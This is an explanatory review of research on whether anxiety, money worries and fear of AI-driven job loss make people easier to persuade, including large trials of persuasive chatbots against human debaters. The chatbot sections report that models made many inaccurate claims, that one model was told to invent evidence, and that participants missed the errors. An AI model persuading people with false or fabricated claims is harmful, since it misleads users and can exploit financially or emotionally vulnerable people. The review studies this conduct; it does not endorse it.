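| Perceived quality of good or bad estimates, 1 to 7 (5a) | 5.44 | 3.86 | 5.56 | 5.29 |
| Weight given to an adviser accurate 80% or 50% of the time (5c) | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Weight given to an adviser without or with a conflict of interest (6) | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.58 | 0.61 |

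Calm people gave good advice more weight than poor advice, while anxious people weighted both about the same. Suppose a jar holds $20 and someone first guesses $14. If a good adviser suggests $19, the weights from Experiment 5c would move a calm person to $15.70 and an anxious person to $16.80, which is closer to the true amount. But if a poor adviser suggests $8, the calm person drops only to about $13.30, while the anxious person drops to $10.40. On these figures, anxiety helps people when a chatbot is reliable but seriously harms their judgment when it isn't.

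The statistical evidence that anxiety affects discernment is uneven. The relevant test is whether calm and anxious people differ in how much they distinguish good advice from bad. That difference was clear in Experiments 5a and 5c, but fell short of the usual 5% threshold in Experiment 6 (p < 0.07) and in Experiment 5b (p = 0.08), which gave 189 students reasonable or extreme estimates. In Experiment 6, it was significant only among participants whose first guess was below the advice.

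Some of the effects are also surprisingly large. In Experiment 5c, anxious students gave the less accurate adviser a weight of 0.60, while calm students gave the same adviser 0.11, a gap of about 1.4 standard deviations. That is a large effect for a short essay about an unrelated worry. Large effects in small samples often shrink when other researchers repeat the study.

### How far the advice experiments can be trusted

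In 2023 Data Colada, a blog by behavioural scientists who scrutinize published research, alleged that four of Gino's papers contained fabricated data. The advice paper was not among them. A Harvard investigation concluded that she had committed research misconduct (Bloomberg Law, *Harvard Professor’s Defamation Claim Tossed by Federal Judge*, 2024). Gino denies this and said in her lawsuit against Harvard that she never fabricated data (Fortune, 2023).

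Harvard revoked Francesca Gino's tenure in 2025. In November 2026 a federal judge ruled for the university on all eight of her claims (Chavez 2026, *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino's Claims, Averting Trial*). Gino has since asked the judge to reconsider the breach of contract claim (Chavez and Devine Guzmán 2026, *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling*).

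This makes it important to check the advice experiments, though it doesn't show that anything is wrong with them. Brooks and Schweitzer answered questions about each experiment for *Anxiety, Advice, And The Ability To Discern*, part of the Many Co-Authors project, in which Gino's collaborators record where the data for their joint papers came from.

| Experiment | What it tested | Was Gino involved in collecting the data? | Did either co-author ever have the raw data? |
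|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Seeking and using advice | Yes | No |
| 2 | Anxiety compared with anger | Yes | No |
| 3 | Advice on a maths problem | Yes | No |
| 4 | Confidence or distraction | Neither knows | Schweitzer no, Brooks doesn't know |
| 5a | Judging good and bad advice | Neither knows | Schweitzer no, Brooks doesn't know |
| 5b | Using extreme advice | Yes | No |
| 5c | Adviser's past accuracy | Neither knows | Schweitzer no, Brooks yes but not any more |
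| 6 | Adviser's conflict of interest | Yes | No |

Neither co-author has the data needed to reproduce the results of any of the eight experiments. Researchers often lose old data, so this isn't evidence of fabrication, but without the data readers can't rule out fabrication or ordinary mistakes. Experiment 3 contains at least one apparent mistake. The text describes anxious students as less confident, but the printed averages show them as more confident (3.62 against 3.00). Someone may have swapped the two numbers, but only the data could settle that.

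Replication would resolve most of these doubts, but no independent team appears to have published a direct replication of the anxiety result. The nearest evidence is discouraging or beside the point:

- Don Moore, who wrote an earlier paper with Gino on how the difficulty of a task affects the use of advice, reports that a replication failed to confirm its results. In Many Co-Authors' *Effects Of Task Difficulty On Use Of Advice*, he writes that he is unsure what to think about the paper's claims.
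- Leon, Weidemann and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive and Emotional Factors Influencing the Incorporation of Advice Into Decision Making*, gave 156 Australian adults a similar task with jars of coins. People with more symptoms of depression did not take significantly more advice overall. Depression often accompanies anxiety, but the study didn't test anxiety itself.
- Leon, Weidemann and Bailey (2025), in *Age, Anger, and Gratitude*, tried to induce emotions by having people write about past experiences, much as Gino and colleagues had done. The method failed to produce the intended emotions, and the study had no anxiety condition.

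The idea that less confident people take more advice has better support. In *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?*, people discounted advice less when they were less confident. In a preregistered analysis in *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, people who were less certain of their first risk estimates revised them more after advice. Across three studies with 793 people, Schultze, Gerlach and Rittich (2018) found that those who considered themselves more competent took less advice (*Some People Heed Advice Less than Others*).

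Gino and colleagues' claim that low confidence makes people rely more on advice is reasonably secure. Their claim that anxiety lowers confidence is plausible, but the evidence cited here comes from their own experiments. Their claim that anxiety makes people worse at telling good advice from bad most needs replication. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) covered 129 datasets and found that information suggesting the quality of the advice was the only unique predictor of how much weight people gave it. If anxiety makes people ignore such information, it removes the most important influence on how they use advice.

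### The case that everyone moves by similar amounts

Coppock's view, called "parallel updating", is that information moves different groups by about the same amount. If one group starts at 30 on a scale of support for a policy and another at 60, the same message might move them to 35 and 65. On a graph, the lines joining each group's opinions before and after the message would be parallel. If this also applied to anxiety, anxious people would be no more susceptible than anyone else.

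*Updating in Parallel under Threat* (Georgarakis, 2021) reports four survey experiments on terrorism, Covid-19, climate change and natural disasters, conducted after real crises with a total of 9,110 Americans. The experiments varied what people read, including party positions, factual information, differently framed arguments, and reminders of the September 11 attacks and Hurricane Harvey. People's opinions moved slightly in the direction of the information, regardless of their politics or personal characteristics.

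This is good evidence that a threatening environment doesn't make groups react in opposite ways, but it is little evidence about anxious individuals. The threat was mostly part of the background all participants shared, so there was no unthreatened group for comparison. The only emotion Georgarakis induced was disgust, which Clifford and Jerit found can reduce the search for information. In his results, information about one policy usually didn't affect opinions about unrelated policies, but emotionally strong material sometimes did.

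### How both could be right

Groups can update in parallel even if anxiety makes people easier to persuade, because the groups that researchers usually compare contain both anxious and calm people. Suppose 30% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans are anxious, and an argument moves anxious people by 8 points and calm people by 5. Both parties then move by an average of 5.9 points. Even if 40% of one party were anxious, its average would rise only to 6.2, and few surveys could detect that 0.3-point difference.

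The effect of anxiety may also depend on the kind of message. In the advice experiments, people received a number or an answer without reasons, on a question where they had little knowledge and no prior commitment, so they had to decide how far to trust the source. Someone reading an argument about trade policy can judge its content and may already have a firm opinion. Low self-confidence would likely matter more in the first situation, so anxiety might increase reliance on bare recommendations without making reasoned arguments more persuasive. The weak associations in the 2023 study are consistent with this explanation, but also with anxiety having a small effect on responses to both kinds of message. An experiment could distinguish the two by making a random subset of people anxious, then giving everyone both bare recommendations and reasoned arguments. The large chatbot trials discussed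 later compare subgroups, but they did not randomize anxiety.

Anxiety may also expose people to more persuasion, even if it doesn't make them easier to persuade. Most persuasion experiments can't detect this because they give everyone the same message, but Experiment 1 let students choose whether to see the advice. If students who declined the advice are counted as giving it no weight, the anxious group gave it an average weight of about 0.50, compared with 0.28 for the calm group. If the anxious students who asked for advice had given it only as much weight as the calm students who asked, the anxious group would still have moved about a quarter further toward the advice than the calm group, because more of them asked for it. Nobody can now check the data behind this calculation.

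## What financial hardship and fear of job loss do to judgement

In the advice experiments, anxious people seemed to rely on others because they lost confidence, not because they were distracted. Some research on poverty gives distraction a much larger role. On this view, someone wondering how to pay the rent has less attention left for everything else, which would include spotting flaws in an argument. The best-known experiments strongly support this idea, but most later tests do not.

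Fear of losing a job might also change which messages appeal to people. Several research teams have told people that automation or AI threatens jobs, then asked about their politics.

### An expensive car repair

In *Poverty Impedes Cognitive Function* (2013), Mani, Mullainathan and colleagues asked shoppers at a New Jersey mall to imagine that their car needed repairs. They could pay in full, take out a loan or risk leaving the car as it was. The repair cost about $150 for a random half of the shoppers and about $1,500 for the rest.

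While they thought it over, the shoppers took two tests. In Raven's matrices, a common part of IQ tests, they chose the shape that completed a pattern. In the other test, which measured how well they could override an impulse, they pressed a key on the same side as some figures but on the opposite side from others.

The researchers then split the shoppers into a richer and a poorer half. They divided each household's income by the square root of the number of people in it, so a family of four on $60,000 counted the same as a single person on $30,000. The poorer half came from roughly the bottom quarter or third of American incomes, so most were not destitute.

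Rich and poor shoppers did about equally well on the tests when the repair was cheap. When it was expensive, the poor did much worse, while the rich did as well as before. The results were similar when shoppers earned 25 cents for each correct answer, and when they finished dealing with the repair before starting the tests. This pattern did not appear when the problems used the same numbers but had nothing to do with money, so fear of large numbers can't explain it.

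Imagining a repair bill had effects of about 0.9 standard deviations, which Mani and colleagues compare to losing a night's sleep or about 13 IQ points. That is a very large effect for a hypothetical expense, and each experiment that found it had only about 100 participants.

### Farmers before and after harvest

The same team tested 464 sugarcane farmers in Tamil Nadu, India, whose sugarcane income arrives once a year. In the two weeks before the first test, 78% had pawned belongings and 99% had loans. After the harvest, the figures were 4% and 13%.

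The farmers solved an average of 4.35 out of 10 Raven's problems before harvest and 5.45 after. They also did a version of the Stroop task with numbers, in which the right answer to "5 5 5" is three, because there are three digits. It took them 146 seconds before harvest and 131 after, when they also made fewer errors.

The time of year does not explain the difference in scores before and after harvest. Sugar mills stagger the harvest, so the same month came before it for some farmers and after it for others. Hard work and worry about the crop do not explain the difference either. At the first test, 316 farmers had already harvested but were still waiting for the money, and their results were similar. Another 100 farmers first took the tests after harvest and did about as well on Raven's and on Stroop speed as those retaking them, which suggests that practice mattered little, except perhaps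 for Stroop errors.

Stress did not seem to explain the result either. In an earlier pilot with 188 farmers, heart rate and blood pressure were higher before harvest, but adjusting for them did not change the effect on Stroop errors. Hardship might therefore impair thinking even in people who are not especially anxious. The evidence is weak, though, because blood pressure is a crude measure of worry, and Mani and colleagues accept that what they describe could loosely be called stress.

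### The payday study found no effect

In *Poverty and Economic Decision-Making*, Carvalho, Meier and Wang (2016) ran a much larger test in the United States. They randomly assigned 3,821 people with household incomes of $40,000 or less to take an online survey either shortly before or shortly after payday. Those surveyed before payday typically had about a third less in the bank.

They did no worse on any of the cognitive tests. The second of the two studies used the same number task the farmers had done, and the difference in speed was 0.004 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05). Carvalho and colleagues calculate that the equivalent difference for the farmers was 1.12 standard deviations. They also found no difference in risk-taking or in how consistent people's financial choices were.

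Payday may simply be a smaller event than a harvest. The farmers' debts changed far more, but measured by spending, the payday shock was not clearly smaller. Median spending was 20% lower before payday in one study and 33% lower in the other. Among the farmers in the pilot, average spending was only 10% lower before harvest, or 30% lower for goods and services other than food. People in the second payday study also reported being somewhat more preoccupied with money before payday, yet they performed just as well.

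In *Scarcity and Cognitive Function around Payday* (2020), Mani, Mullainathan and colleagues replied that the second study's comparison of people before and after payday was too imprecise. Nearly half of its participants had two paydays in the month, and someone paid every two weeks who is tested seven days before one payday is also seven days past the previous one. Participants also knew when their money would arrive, which may have made the wait less worrying. When Mani and colleagues reanalysed the data by distance from payday, they linked the days closest to it with a greater mental burden.

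The point about timing is fair, but the reanalysis is weaker evidence than the original comparison. Carvalho and colleagues randomly assigned people to answer before or after payday. But people chose which day to answer, and those who put it off may differ from those who answered at once. If the effect appears only in the last few days before payday, the problem is much smaller than the 2013 experiments suggested. Neither study shows what years of poverty do, since the farmers and the Americans waiting for payday both knew more money was coming.

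### Most scarcity experiments did not replicate

O'Donnell, Dev and colleagues (2021), in *Empirical audit and review and an assessment of evidentiary value*, repeated 20 experiments on the psychology of scarcity. They chose experiments they could run online from papers that cited an influential 2012 article on the subject. Many of the experiments asked people to recall or imagine going without something. The team published its plans in advance and used samples 2.5 times as large as the originals.

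Only four of the 20 replications gave a statistically significant result. The effect was smaller than the original in 80% of the replications and in the opposite direction in 30%.

The audit had some mistakes. O'Donnell, Dev and colleagues (2022), in *Correction for O'Donnell et al., Empirical audit and review*, withdrew one replication because its materials differed from the original ones, and noted that two of the 20 original results had not been significant. Without those three, the success rate is still less than a quarter. The team behind the 2012 article and a colleague objected to the audit in *A scarcity literature mischaracterized with an empirical audit* (2023). They had also found errors in the analysis of two replications of their work, but fixing these barely changed the estimates.

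In their audit, O'Donnell and colleagues found that thinking about scarcity had minimal effects on cognitive ability. This undermines the idea that merely thinking about lacking money makes people reason badly. However, the audit did not include the farmers, and an online exercise about scarcity is a poor substitute for being in debt.

In three of the four successes, researchers made people think about a financial constraint and then asked them to make a financial or consumer decision. Feeling poor may therefore change what people do with money without making them worse at thinking in general.

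### Needing the money now

In the payday study, for example, participants divided $500 between an earlier and a later payment, with interest on the later one. When the earlier payment could go out that same day, people surveyed before payday shifted about $10.60 more towards it than people surveyed after payday.

The same people were no more impatient when choosing between a short survey soon and a longer one later, although their choices about money look like impatience. The effect on money also appeared only among people without a credit card, but the difference between them and cardholders was not significant. Carvalho and colleagues think people simply needed the cash. If so, an advertisement for a same-day loan would appeal to them more before payday even though their reasoning was no worse, and a chatbot would not have to confuse them to sell them one.

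If hardship did reduce attention, its effect on persuasion would depend on the quality of the argument. A distracted person would miss the flaw in a weak argument for remortgaging the house, but could also fail to follow a strong argument against it. They would be worse at telling good arguments from bad, but not necessarily easier to persuade overall.

Hardship may also make people rely more on habit. *On the psychology of poverty* (Haushofer and Fehr, 2014) reviewed evidence that poverty causes stress and negative emotions, which may limit attention and favour habits over deliberate choices. Affective intelligence theory, by contrast, predicts that anxiety interrupts habits. A person who has been poor for years might therefore be harder to talk out of a routine than someone who has just had a fright, but this is only a guess because none of these studies measured persuasion.

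### More scams or more gullible victims?

Fraud is the most obvious way persuasion can harm people who are short of money, but a high rate of fraud among them would not show that they are easier to fool, because they may also be targeted more often. Suppose fraudsters send six fake loan offers a year to each of 1,000 people in debt, and two a year to each of 1,000 people without debts. If one offer in 200 succeeds in both groups, there will be 30 successful frauds among the people in debt and 10 among the others, even though the two groups are equally likely to fall for any given offer.

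Surveys that ask only about losses can't measure susceptibility to fraud, because they don't count how many fraudulent offers people received. They also have trouble separating cause from effect, because losing money to fraud can itself cause financial difficulty. Researchers should therefore measure people's finances before the fraud occurs.

The experiments above did not test whether financial strain makes people more likely to fall for fraud. Mani and colleagues do mention that predatory lenders in poor areas may explain some high-interest borrowing, and that poverty leaves less room for error, so the same mistake can do more damage. The payday results also suggest that an offer of immediate cash may be unusually attractive to someone who has run out of money. Experiments discussed later test whether AI can manipulate people's investment choices.

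### Why anxious people lean left on economic policy

Threat could also change which political messages people like. *Why Anxious People Lean to the Left on Economic Policy* combines four representative surveys from the United States and the Netherlands with two online experiments, covering nearly 18,000 people. The surveys measured trait anxiety, some with a single question about whether respondents were "anxious, easily upset".

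The most anxious people were 7 to 18 points further left than the least anxious on a 100-point scale of economic views. They were more likely to support welfare spending, public healthcare and taxes on the rich. These differences are adjusted for age, education, income, home ownership, employment, health insurance and other personality traits. Anxiety predicted economic views about as well as income did, or slightly less well. It was not consistently related to views on abortion, same-sex marriage or immigration.

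The researchers attribute this to anxious people being especially sensitive to rejection, which makes them feel in need of care. Two of the surveys asked about social support. Among people who felt they had little, the most anxious were 22 points further left than the least anxious in one survey and 33 points further left in the other. There was no clear difference among people who felt well supported.

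To test this, the researchers had people write a short profile for a fake online group. A random half received six "likes", the average for the group, while the rest were rejected with only one. In the first experiment, with 378 people, rejection made no difference overall to the link between anxiety and economic views. In the second, with 913 people, the most anxious were 35 points further left than the least anxious among those who had been rejected, but only 6 points further left among those who hadn't. When the two experiments were combined, the interaction between anxiety and rejection was statistically significant. Rejection also strengthened the link between anxiety and liberal social views, which the researchers had not predicted.

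These results suggest that anxious people are more likely to welcome a promise of protection. Stark, Johnson and colleagues likewise argue in *Anxiety, Insecurity, and Redistribution in the UK 'Red Wall'* that anxiety can drive support for progressive policies, although people in Britain often associate anxiety with the far right. But people can agree with a message without being persuaded by it, and an anxious person who already supports higher welfare spending may have little room to become more supportive.

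Anxious people leaned left to about the same extent whether or not they were financially secure. This is a reason to be wary of assuming that anxiety and hardship reinforce each other, though a survey of opinions can't show whether they combine to make people easier to persuade.

### Telling people that machines may take their jobs

Researchers can randomly change what people believe about the future of work, most directly by showing workers a threat to their own job. According to Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Anelli and colleagues (2025) showed workers videos of language models performing the most frequent core task of their occupation. The videos affected support for policies that restrict technology, such as an automation tax and AI regulation, but not for ordinary redistribution. Battiston and colleagues also cite Borwein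 and colleagues (2024), who found that automation and AI did not increase support for candidates willing to protect workers the way offshoring did.

Battiston and colleagues tested political messages about automation and AI on 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Participants read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement from a fictitious politician, or no statement. Among those who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised this share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6.

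All three statements, even the optimistic one, slightly increased support for redistribution. People who read the pessimistic statement were more supportive of taxing robots than those who read the optimistic one.

Reading about AI did not make people more politically active. Statements that were not pessimistic reduced willingness to sign a petition by about 3 points. Around 43% of all participants said they intended to sign one, but only about 3% did.

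The pessimistic statement had more effect on people who started out positive about these technologies, and the optimistic statement had more effect on those who started out negative. People who were already worried about AI were less moved by the warning, perhaps because they had little room to become more worried or had heard the arguments before. Frightening claims about AI might change more minds among people who are not yet frightened.

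Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) tried the reverse, giving Americans and Germans scientific information about the likely effects of automation. The information reduced their concerns, but it shifted their policy preferences in opposite directions depending on what they had believed about the future of work. This may still be consistent with Coppock's finding that information moves everyone the same way. If one person expects automation to destroy half of all jobs and another expects it to destroy none, an estimate of 10% should move both towards 10%, which reassures the first and worries the second. The average change could be close to zero even if both had changed their minds considerably.

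Fear of AI may also affect whom people trust. *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement* (Granulo, Raff and Fuchs, 2026) uses experiments in the United States and Britain and a survey of 37,079 people in 38 European countries, who tended to see AI as replacing jobs rather than creating them. Telling people that AI replaces jobs significantly reduced their trust in democratic institutions, according to the University of Vienna's *Perceiving AI as a 'job killer' negatively influences attitudes towards democracy*. By contrast, news of a smallpox outbreak increased trust in health agencies in Albertson and Gadarian's experiment. Perhaps people think health agencies can stop an epidemic but doubt that governments will protect their jobs.

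All these experiments show that messages about job loss can change political views, at least a little. They do not show that people who fear for their jobs are easier to persuade, because the same message was used to frighten and to persuade. To test susceptibility, researchers would have to separate the two. They could tell a random half of workers that their occupation is at high risk, then have all the workers talk to a chatbot about something else, such as a pension or a diet.

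### Why income is a poor measure of economic threat

Most surveys ask about income, but it is not a good measure of hardship, let alone economic threat. Everyone in the payday research had a low household income, yet about half of the participants in the first study and 60% in the second had experienced none of the difficulties on the researchers' list in the past year. These included going without meals, failing to pay a utility bill and taking out a payday loan. Mani and colleagues define poverty as the gap between a person's needs and the resources to meet them, so someone with a good salary and large debts could count as poor.

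Income is an even poorer measure of threat, which concerns the future. An LSE blog post on economic insecurity in Britain instead measures how household income has changed over the past five years, giving more weight to recent changes. If two people both earn £30,000 now, the one who earned £45,000 five years ago has more reason to worry about the future than the one who earned £22,000.

Asking people directly is better still, but the question has to be about their own job. In Arntz and colleagues' surveys, a majority saw digital technology and automation as a major threat to employment overall, but only a quarter were concerned about their own prospects. So a question about whether AI will destroy jobs would count many people as threatened who feel safe in their own. A later section discusses EU law's own concept of economic vulnerability.

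Even with a perfect measure, people in hardship or under threat differ from others in many ways that could affect persuasion:

- **Age.** Retired people often have low incomes but no job to lose, and they may use chatbots differently from people in their twenties.
- **Education.** People with less schooling tend to earn less and may have had less practice at picking apart an argument.
- **Health.** Illness can cost someone their job and leave them tired or in pain when they ask for advice. About a fifth of the participants in the payday study reported a disability.
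- **Political knowledge.** People who know little about an issue may have weaker opinions on it. In the climate experiment by Nai and colleagues, political sophistication helped calm people resist arguments.

USC Schaeffer's *Poverty and Decision Making* also notes that bad decisions can cause poverty, and that people with greater cognitive ability may both make better decisions and be less likely to be poor. A survey could therefore find that poor people are easier to persuade even if losing money has no effect on anyone's judgement.

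Researchers usually adjust for these differences statistically, but this can remove part of the effect they want to measure. If unemployment makes people ill, and illness makes them easier to persuade, adjusting for health hides part of the harm unemployment does. It is often better to follow the same people as their circumstances change, as Mani and colleagues did with the farmers. A farmer's education is the same before and after harvest, so it can't explain why he does better once the money arrives. Researchers could similarly test how much chatbots change the same workers' opinions before and after their employer announces redundancies, using different topics each time and comparing the results with those of workers elsewhere.

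## Who was moved in the large experiments with persuasive chatbots

The trials in this section mainly tested how persuasive AI is and what makes it so. Who is most easily persuaded was a secondary question, and no trial followed workers through redundancies or frightened half of its participants. Some did compare subgroups, though, and the findings on how chatbots persuade suggest what anxiety or hardship could add to their effect.

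The clearest difference in the large experiments with persuasive chatbots was between people who initially supported a policy and people who initially opposed it. The published articles contain very little on anxiety or money.

### Chatbots against debaters and fundraisers

Hackenburg and colleagues ran the most demanding comparison of AI and human persuaders. Their four experiments, run between October 2025 and May 2026, included 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 people. In the first three, participants discussed one of ten British policies, such as abolishing the two-child benefit cap or raising the state pension age. A typical conversation took 14 minutes, and nobody told participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

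The researchers gave the humans a lot of help. They recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters voted on which policies to argue for, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them returned for two four-hour coaching sessions. They practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations.

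| Human persuaders | Effect on opinions (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The chatbots moved opinions by 12.9 points. The leads come from separate experiments, so the rows don't all add up to exactly 12.9. Among people who had opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human.

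In the fourth experiment, participants talked to an AI or a professional fundraiser and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The fundraisers' firm had previously raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a control chat, the fundraisers increased the average donation by about 6 pence and the AI by about 17 pence.

This is the closest these experiments came to a financial decision, but it would be a poor measure of susceptibility among people short of money, because someone who needed the pound might keep it no matter how good the appeal was.

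### Chatbots win by making more claims

The chatbots wrote an average of 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited some of the chatbots to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared (a difference of 0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

The limited chatbots also made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, compared with about 37 for the unlimited ones. Across the human and AI conditions, the number of claims closely predicted persuasiveness (R² = 0.89). But there were only a few conditions, and persuaders who make more claims also tend to write more, so the number of claims may not fully explain the differences in persuasiveness.

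Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had earlier found the same pattern on a larger scale in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*. They tested 19 language models on 707 political issues and randomly gave each chatbot one of eight sets of instructions. Chatbots told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for those told only to be as persuasive as possible. Two techniques that human campaigners use, appealing to a person's moral values and drawing out their views before arguing, were less persuasive than the simple instruction to persuade. On average, each additional claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion.

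None of the eight approaches was designed to frighten people, although one included "crisis" in a list of 13 appeals the chatbot might use. The study therefore shows that a chatbot can be very persuasive without fearmongering, but it can't test the suggestion by El-Sayed and colleagues that fearmongering works better on people prone to anxiety.

In a comment quoted in Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters*, University of Sheffield psychologist Tom Stafford argues that if facts persuade people, this is good news about how reasonable people are. Those who are persuaded benefit only if the facts are right.

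### People missed the mistakes

The chatbots' claims were often inaccurate. In the 2025 study, fact-checking software rated 81% of them as accurate overall. But when a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, one of the most persuasive models, was told to use facts and evidence, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

The false claims don't seem to have made the chatbots more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to invent evidence whenever this would help, it persuaded people no better than the same model told to use real evidence. The errors look like a by-product of making so many claims. But in the 2026 experiments, people generally didn't notice inaccurate claims.

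Anxiety may reduce discernment, but it can hardly make people much worse at spotting false claims if they can't spot them when calm. When Gino and colleagues varied an adviser's accuracy, they told students how accurate the adviser had been. Someone reading 37 claims about pension policy isn't told how accurate the source has been.

Anxiety should increase susceptibility more when a chatbot gives users reasons to distrust it, such as disclosing that a lender pays it a commission or contradicting something they know from experience. If Gino and colleagues' results hold up, these warnings would make calm users more sceptical but not anxious ones. Users in the political trials had few such warnings, so the trials may show a smaller difference between anxious and calm people than other settings would.

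Neither study tested whether money worries affect how people handle so many claims. Someone worried about rent might take in little of a 294-word message, or might accept its conclusion without checking the details.

### Most of the effect faded within months

In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues invited all participants back for another survey, typically ten months after the first two experiments and five months after the third. The AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, about 15% of its original size. The human persuaders' effects had also faded substantially. People from the donation experiment received a new £1 bonus, but the earlier conversation no longer had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

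In the 2025 study, which followed people up sooner, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. Together, the two studies suggest that opinions drift most of the way back within a year. However, the 2026 follow-up was not originally planned, and people who answer an invitation months later may differ from those who ignore it.

The fading of these effects is reassuring for opinions on the pension age, which people can easily change back, but much less so for decisions. If a chatbot talks someone into a loan on Monday, they still owe the money when they have second thoughts on Friday. For someone without savings, the size of the effect in the first hour may matter more than how long it lasts.

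Each participant in these experiments also talked about a given policy only briefly. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that people may talk to AI many times, and that researchers haven't yet tested whether repeated conversations sustain the effect. If someone asks a chatbot about the same worry every evening, the effect might not have time to fade. If anxious people do this more than others, they could be persuaded more overall, even if each conversation affects everyone equally.

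### Fourteen comparisons and two differences

The 2026 study also tested whether the AI's advantage over human persuaders differed between kinds of people. The researchers split participants into 49 groups based on 14 characteristics they had chosen in advance. The AI had a statistically significant lead in 45 of the 49 groups, ranging from 3.3 to 9.0 points. The other four groups may have been too small to give a clear answer.

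After a correction for running so many tests, only two of the 14 characteristics made a significant difference:

- **Prior opinion.** As noted earlier, the AI's lead was larger among people relatively opposed to the policy.
- **Knowledge of the issue.** The lead was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little and 5.4 among those who knew more.

The headline figure of 45 groups out of 49 is not evidence about whether anxious or poor people were more susceptible than anyone else. The article describes the characteristics as demographic, political and psychological, and names only the two that mattered. The full list is in an appendix.

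Even a result for anxiety would have the limit noted earlier, that these tests measure only the AI's lead over humans. Here is an invented example in which anxious people are much easier to persuade:

| Points of opinion change | Calm people | Anxious people |
|---|---|---|
| After talking to a human | 7 | 12 |
| After talking to an AI | 13 | 18 |
| AI's lead | 6 | 6 |

The analysis would find no difference between these groups, even though a conversation with the AI moves anxious people 5 points further. It could also wrongly suggest that the AI is more persuasive with anxious people. If humans were unusually bad at persuading them, the AI's lead over humans would be large in that group even if the AI moved them no further than anyone else.

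The analysis was fairly precise about what it did measure. The difference of 1.6 points between more and less knowledgeable people was significant at p < 0.001, which implies a standard error below half a point. At that precision, the analysis would usually detect a difference of about 1.4 points, before correcting for the number of tests. So if the appendix includes a good measure of anxiety, the AI's lead probably doesn't depend much on anxiety.

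Researchers could answer the more useful question without a new experiment for the characteristics already on the list. The team has published its data, so they could compare the AI with the control chat within each group, instead of with human persuaders.

### What prior opinions and knowledge have to do with hardship

The two characteristics that did matter could still create a difference between distressed people and others.

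Anxious people tend to lean left on economic policy, as the surveys from the United States and the Netherlands showed. If the same is true in Britain, anxious people would already be more likely to favour abolishing the two-child benefit cap, so a chatbot arguing for abolition would have less room to move them. They would also be more likely to oppose raising the pension age, so a chatbot arguing for that would have more room. A researcher who tested only one of these policies might conclude that anxious people are hard to persuade or easy to persuade, depending on which one they tested.

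Starting opinions affect persuasion enough that their effect could be mistaken for an effect of anxiety. In the 2025 study, conversations moved participants by 9.4 points on average, but moved those who initially disagreed by 15.2. Any test of anxiety should compare people who started from similar positions, or have chatbots argue each side of the same question. In the 2026 experiments, the chatbots argued only one side of each policy.

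Knowledge is harder to predict. People with less money have often had less education, but they may know more about the policies that affect them. A parent of three who claims benefits probably understands the two-child cap better than a well-paid lawyer. Someone who has just lost a job for the first time may know almost nothing about benefits and need to learn quickly. On this evidence, a sudden loss of income might leave people more open to an AI's claims than long-term poverty would, but only because the subject is new to them.

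### The largest study asked what persuades, not who is persuaded

The 2025 study had 42,357 individual participants, or 76,977 when people who took part more than once are counted each time. That would be enough to detect quite small differences between groups. But the researchers designed the study to compare models, training methods and instructions, and its main results include little about who changed their minds, apart from those initial opponents.

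In parts of the study, the chatbots received personal information to help them tailor their arguments. It included the person's age, gender, education, politics, political knowledge, trust in AI and confidence in their opinion, but not their income, job security or anxiety.

Tailoring added only 0.43 points to the 8.5-point persuasive effect of untailored conversations, and no method of tailoring added more than 1 point. Hackenburg and colleagues take this as support for theories, such as Coppock's parallel updating, in which different people respond to messages in much the same way.

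That inference is reasonable for differences in which arguments work on whom, but not for differences in how far people move overall. If every argument moved anxious people twice as far as calm people, the same argument would work best on both groups, so the chatbot would gain nothing by tailoring its arguments to a person's anxiety.

The researchers also reweighted their key analyses to match the British population by age, sex and education, and the results barely changed. This mildly suggests that education, at least, doesn't matter much, since a large effect might have shifted the averages. Unfortunately, nobody asked participants about money worries. The estimate for tailoring was accurate to within about 0.2 points, so a single question would probably have been enough to detect a difference in susceptibility of about a point.

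### An Italian study that asked about unpaid bills

In *Talk2AI*, a much smaller study, Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues (2026) did ask participants about money. They published 3,080 conversations between 770 Italian adults and four language models. Each person talked to the same model about the same topic once a week for four weeks in spring 2025. The topics were climate change, health misinformation and "math anxiety" (fear of mathematics).

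The study had no dedicated measure of anxiety. The closest was a ten-item personality questionnaire covering five traits, including neuroticism, a tendency towards anxiety and other negative emotions. With about two items per trait, it can give only a rough idea of how anxious someone is.

The study's economic measures were better. Participants said whether they had struggled to pay their bills in the past 12 months, a direct measure of hardship. They also placed themselves on an imaginary ladder running from people with the least money, education and job opportunities to people with the most. This measures subjective social status, which can differ from income. The researchers also asked about employment, but not whether people expected to lose their jobs, so the study provides no evidence about economic threat.

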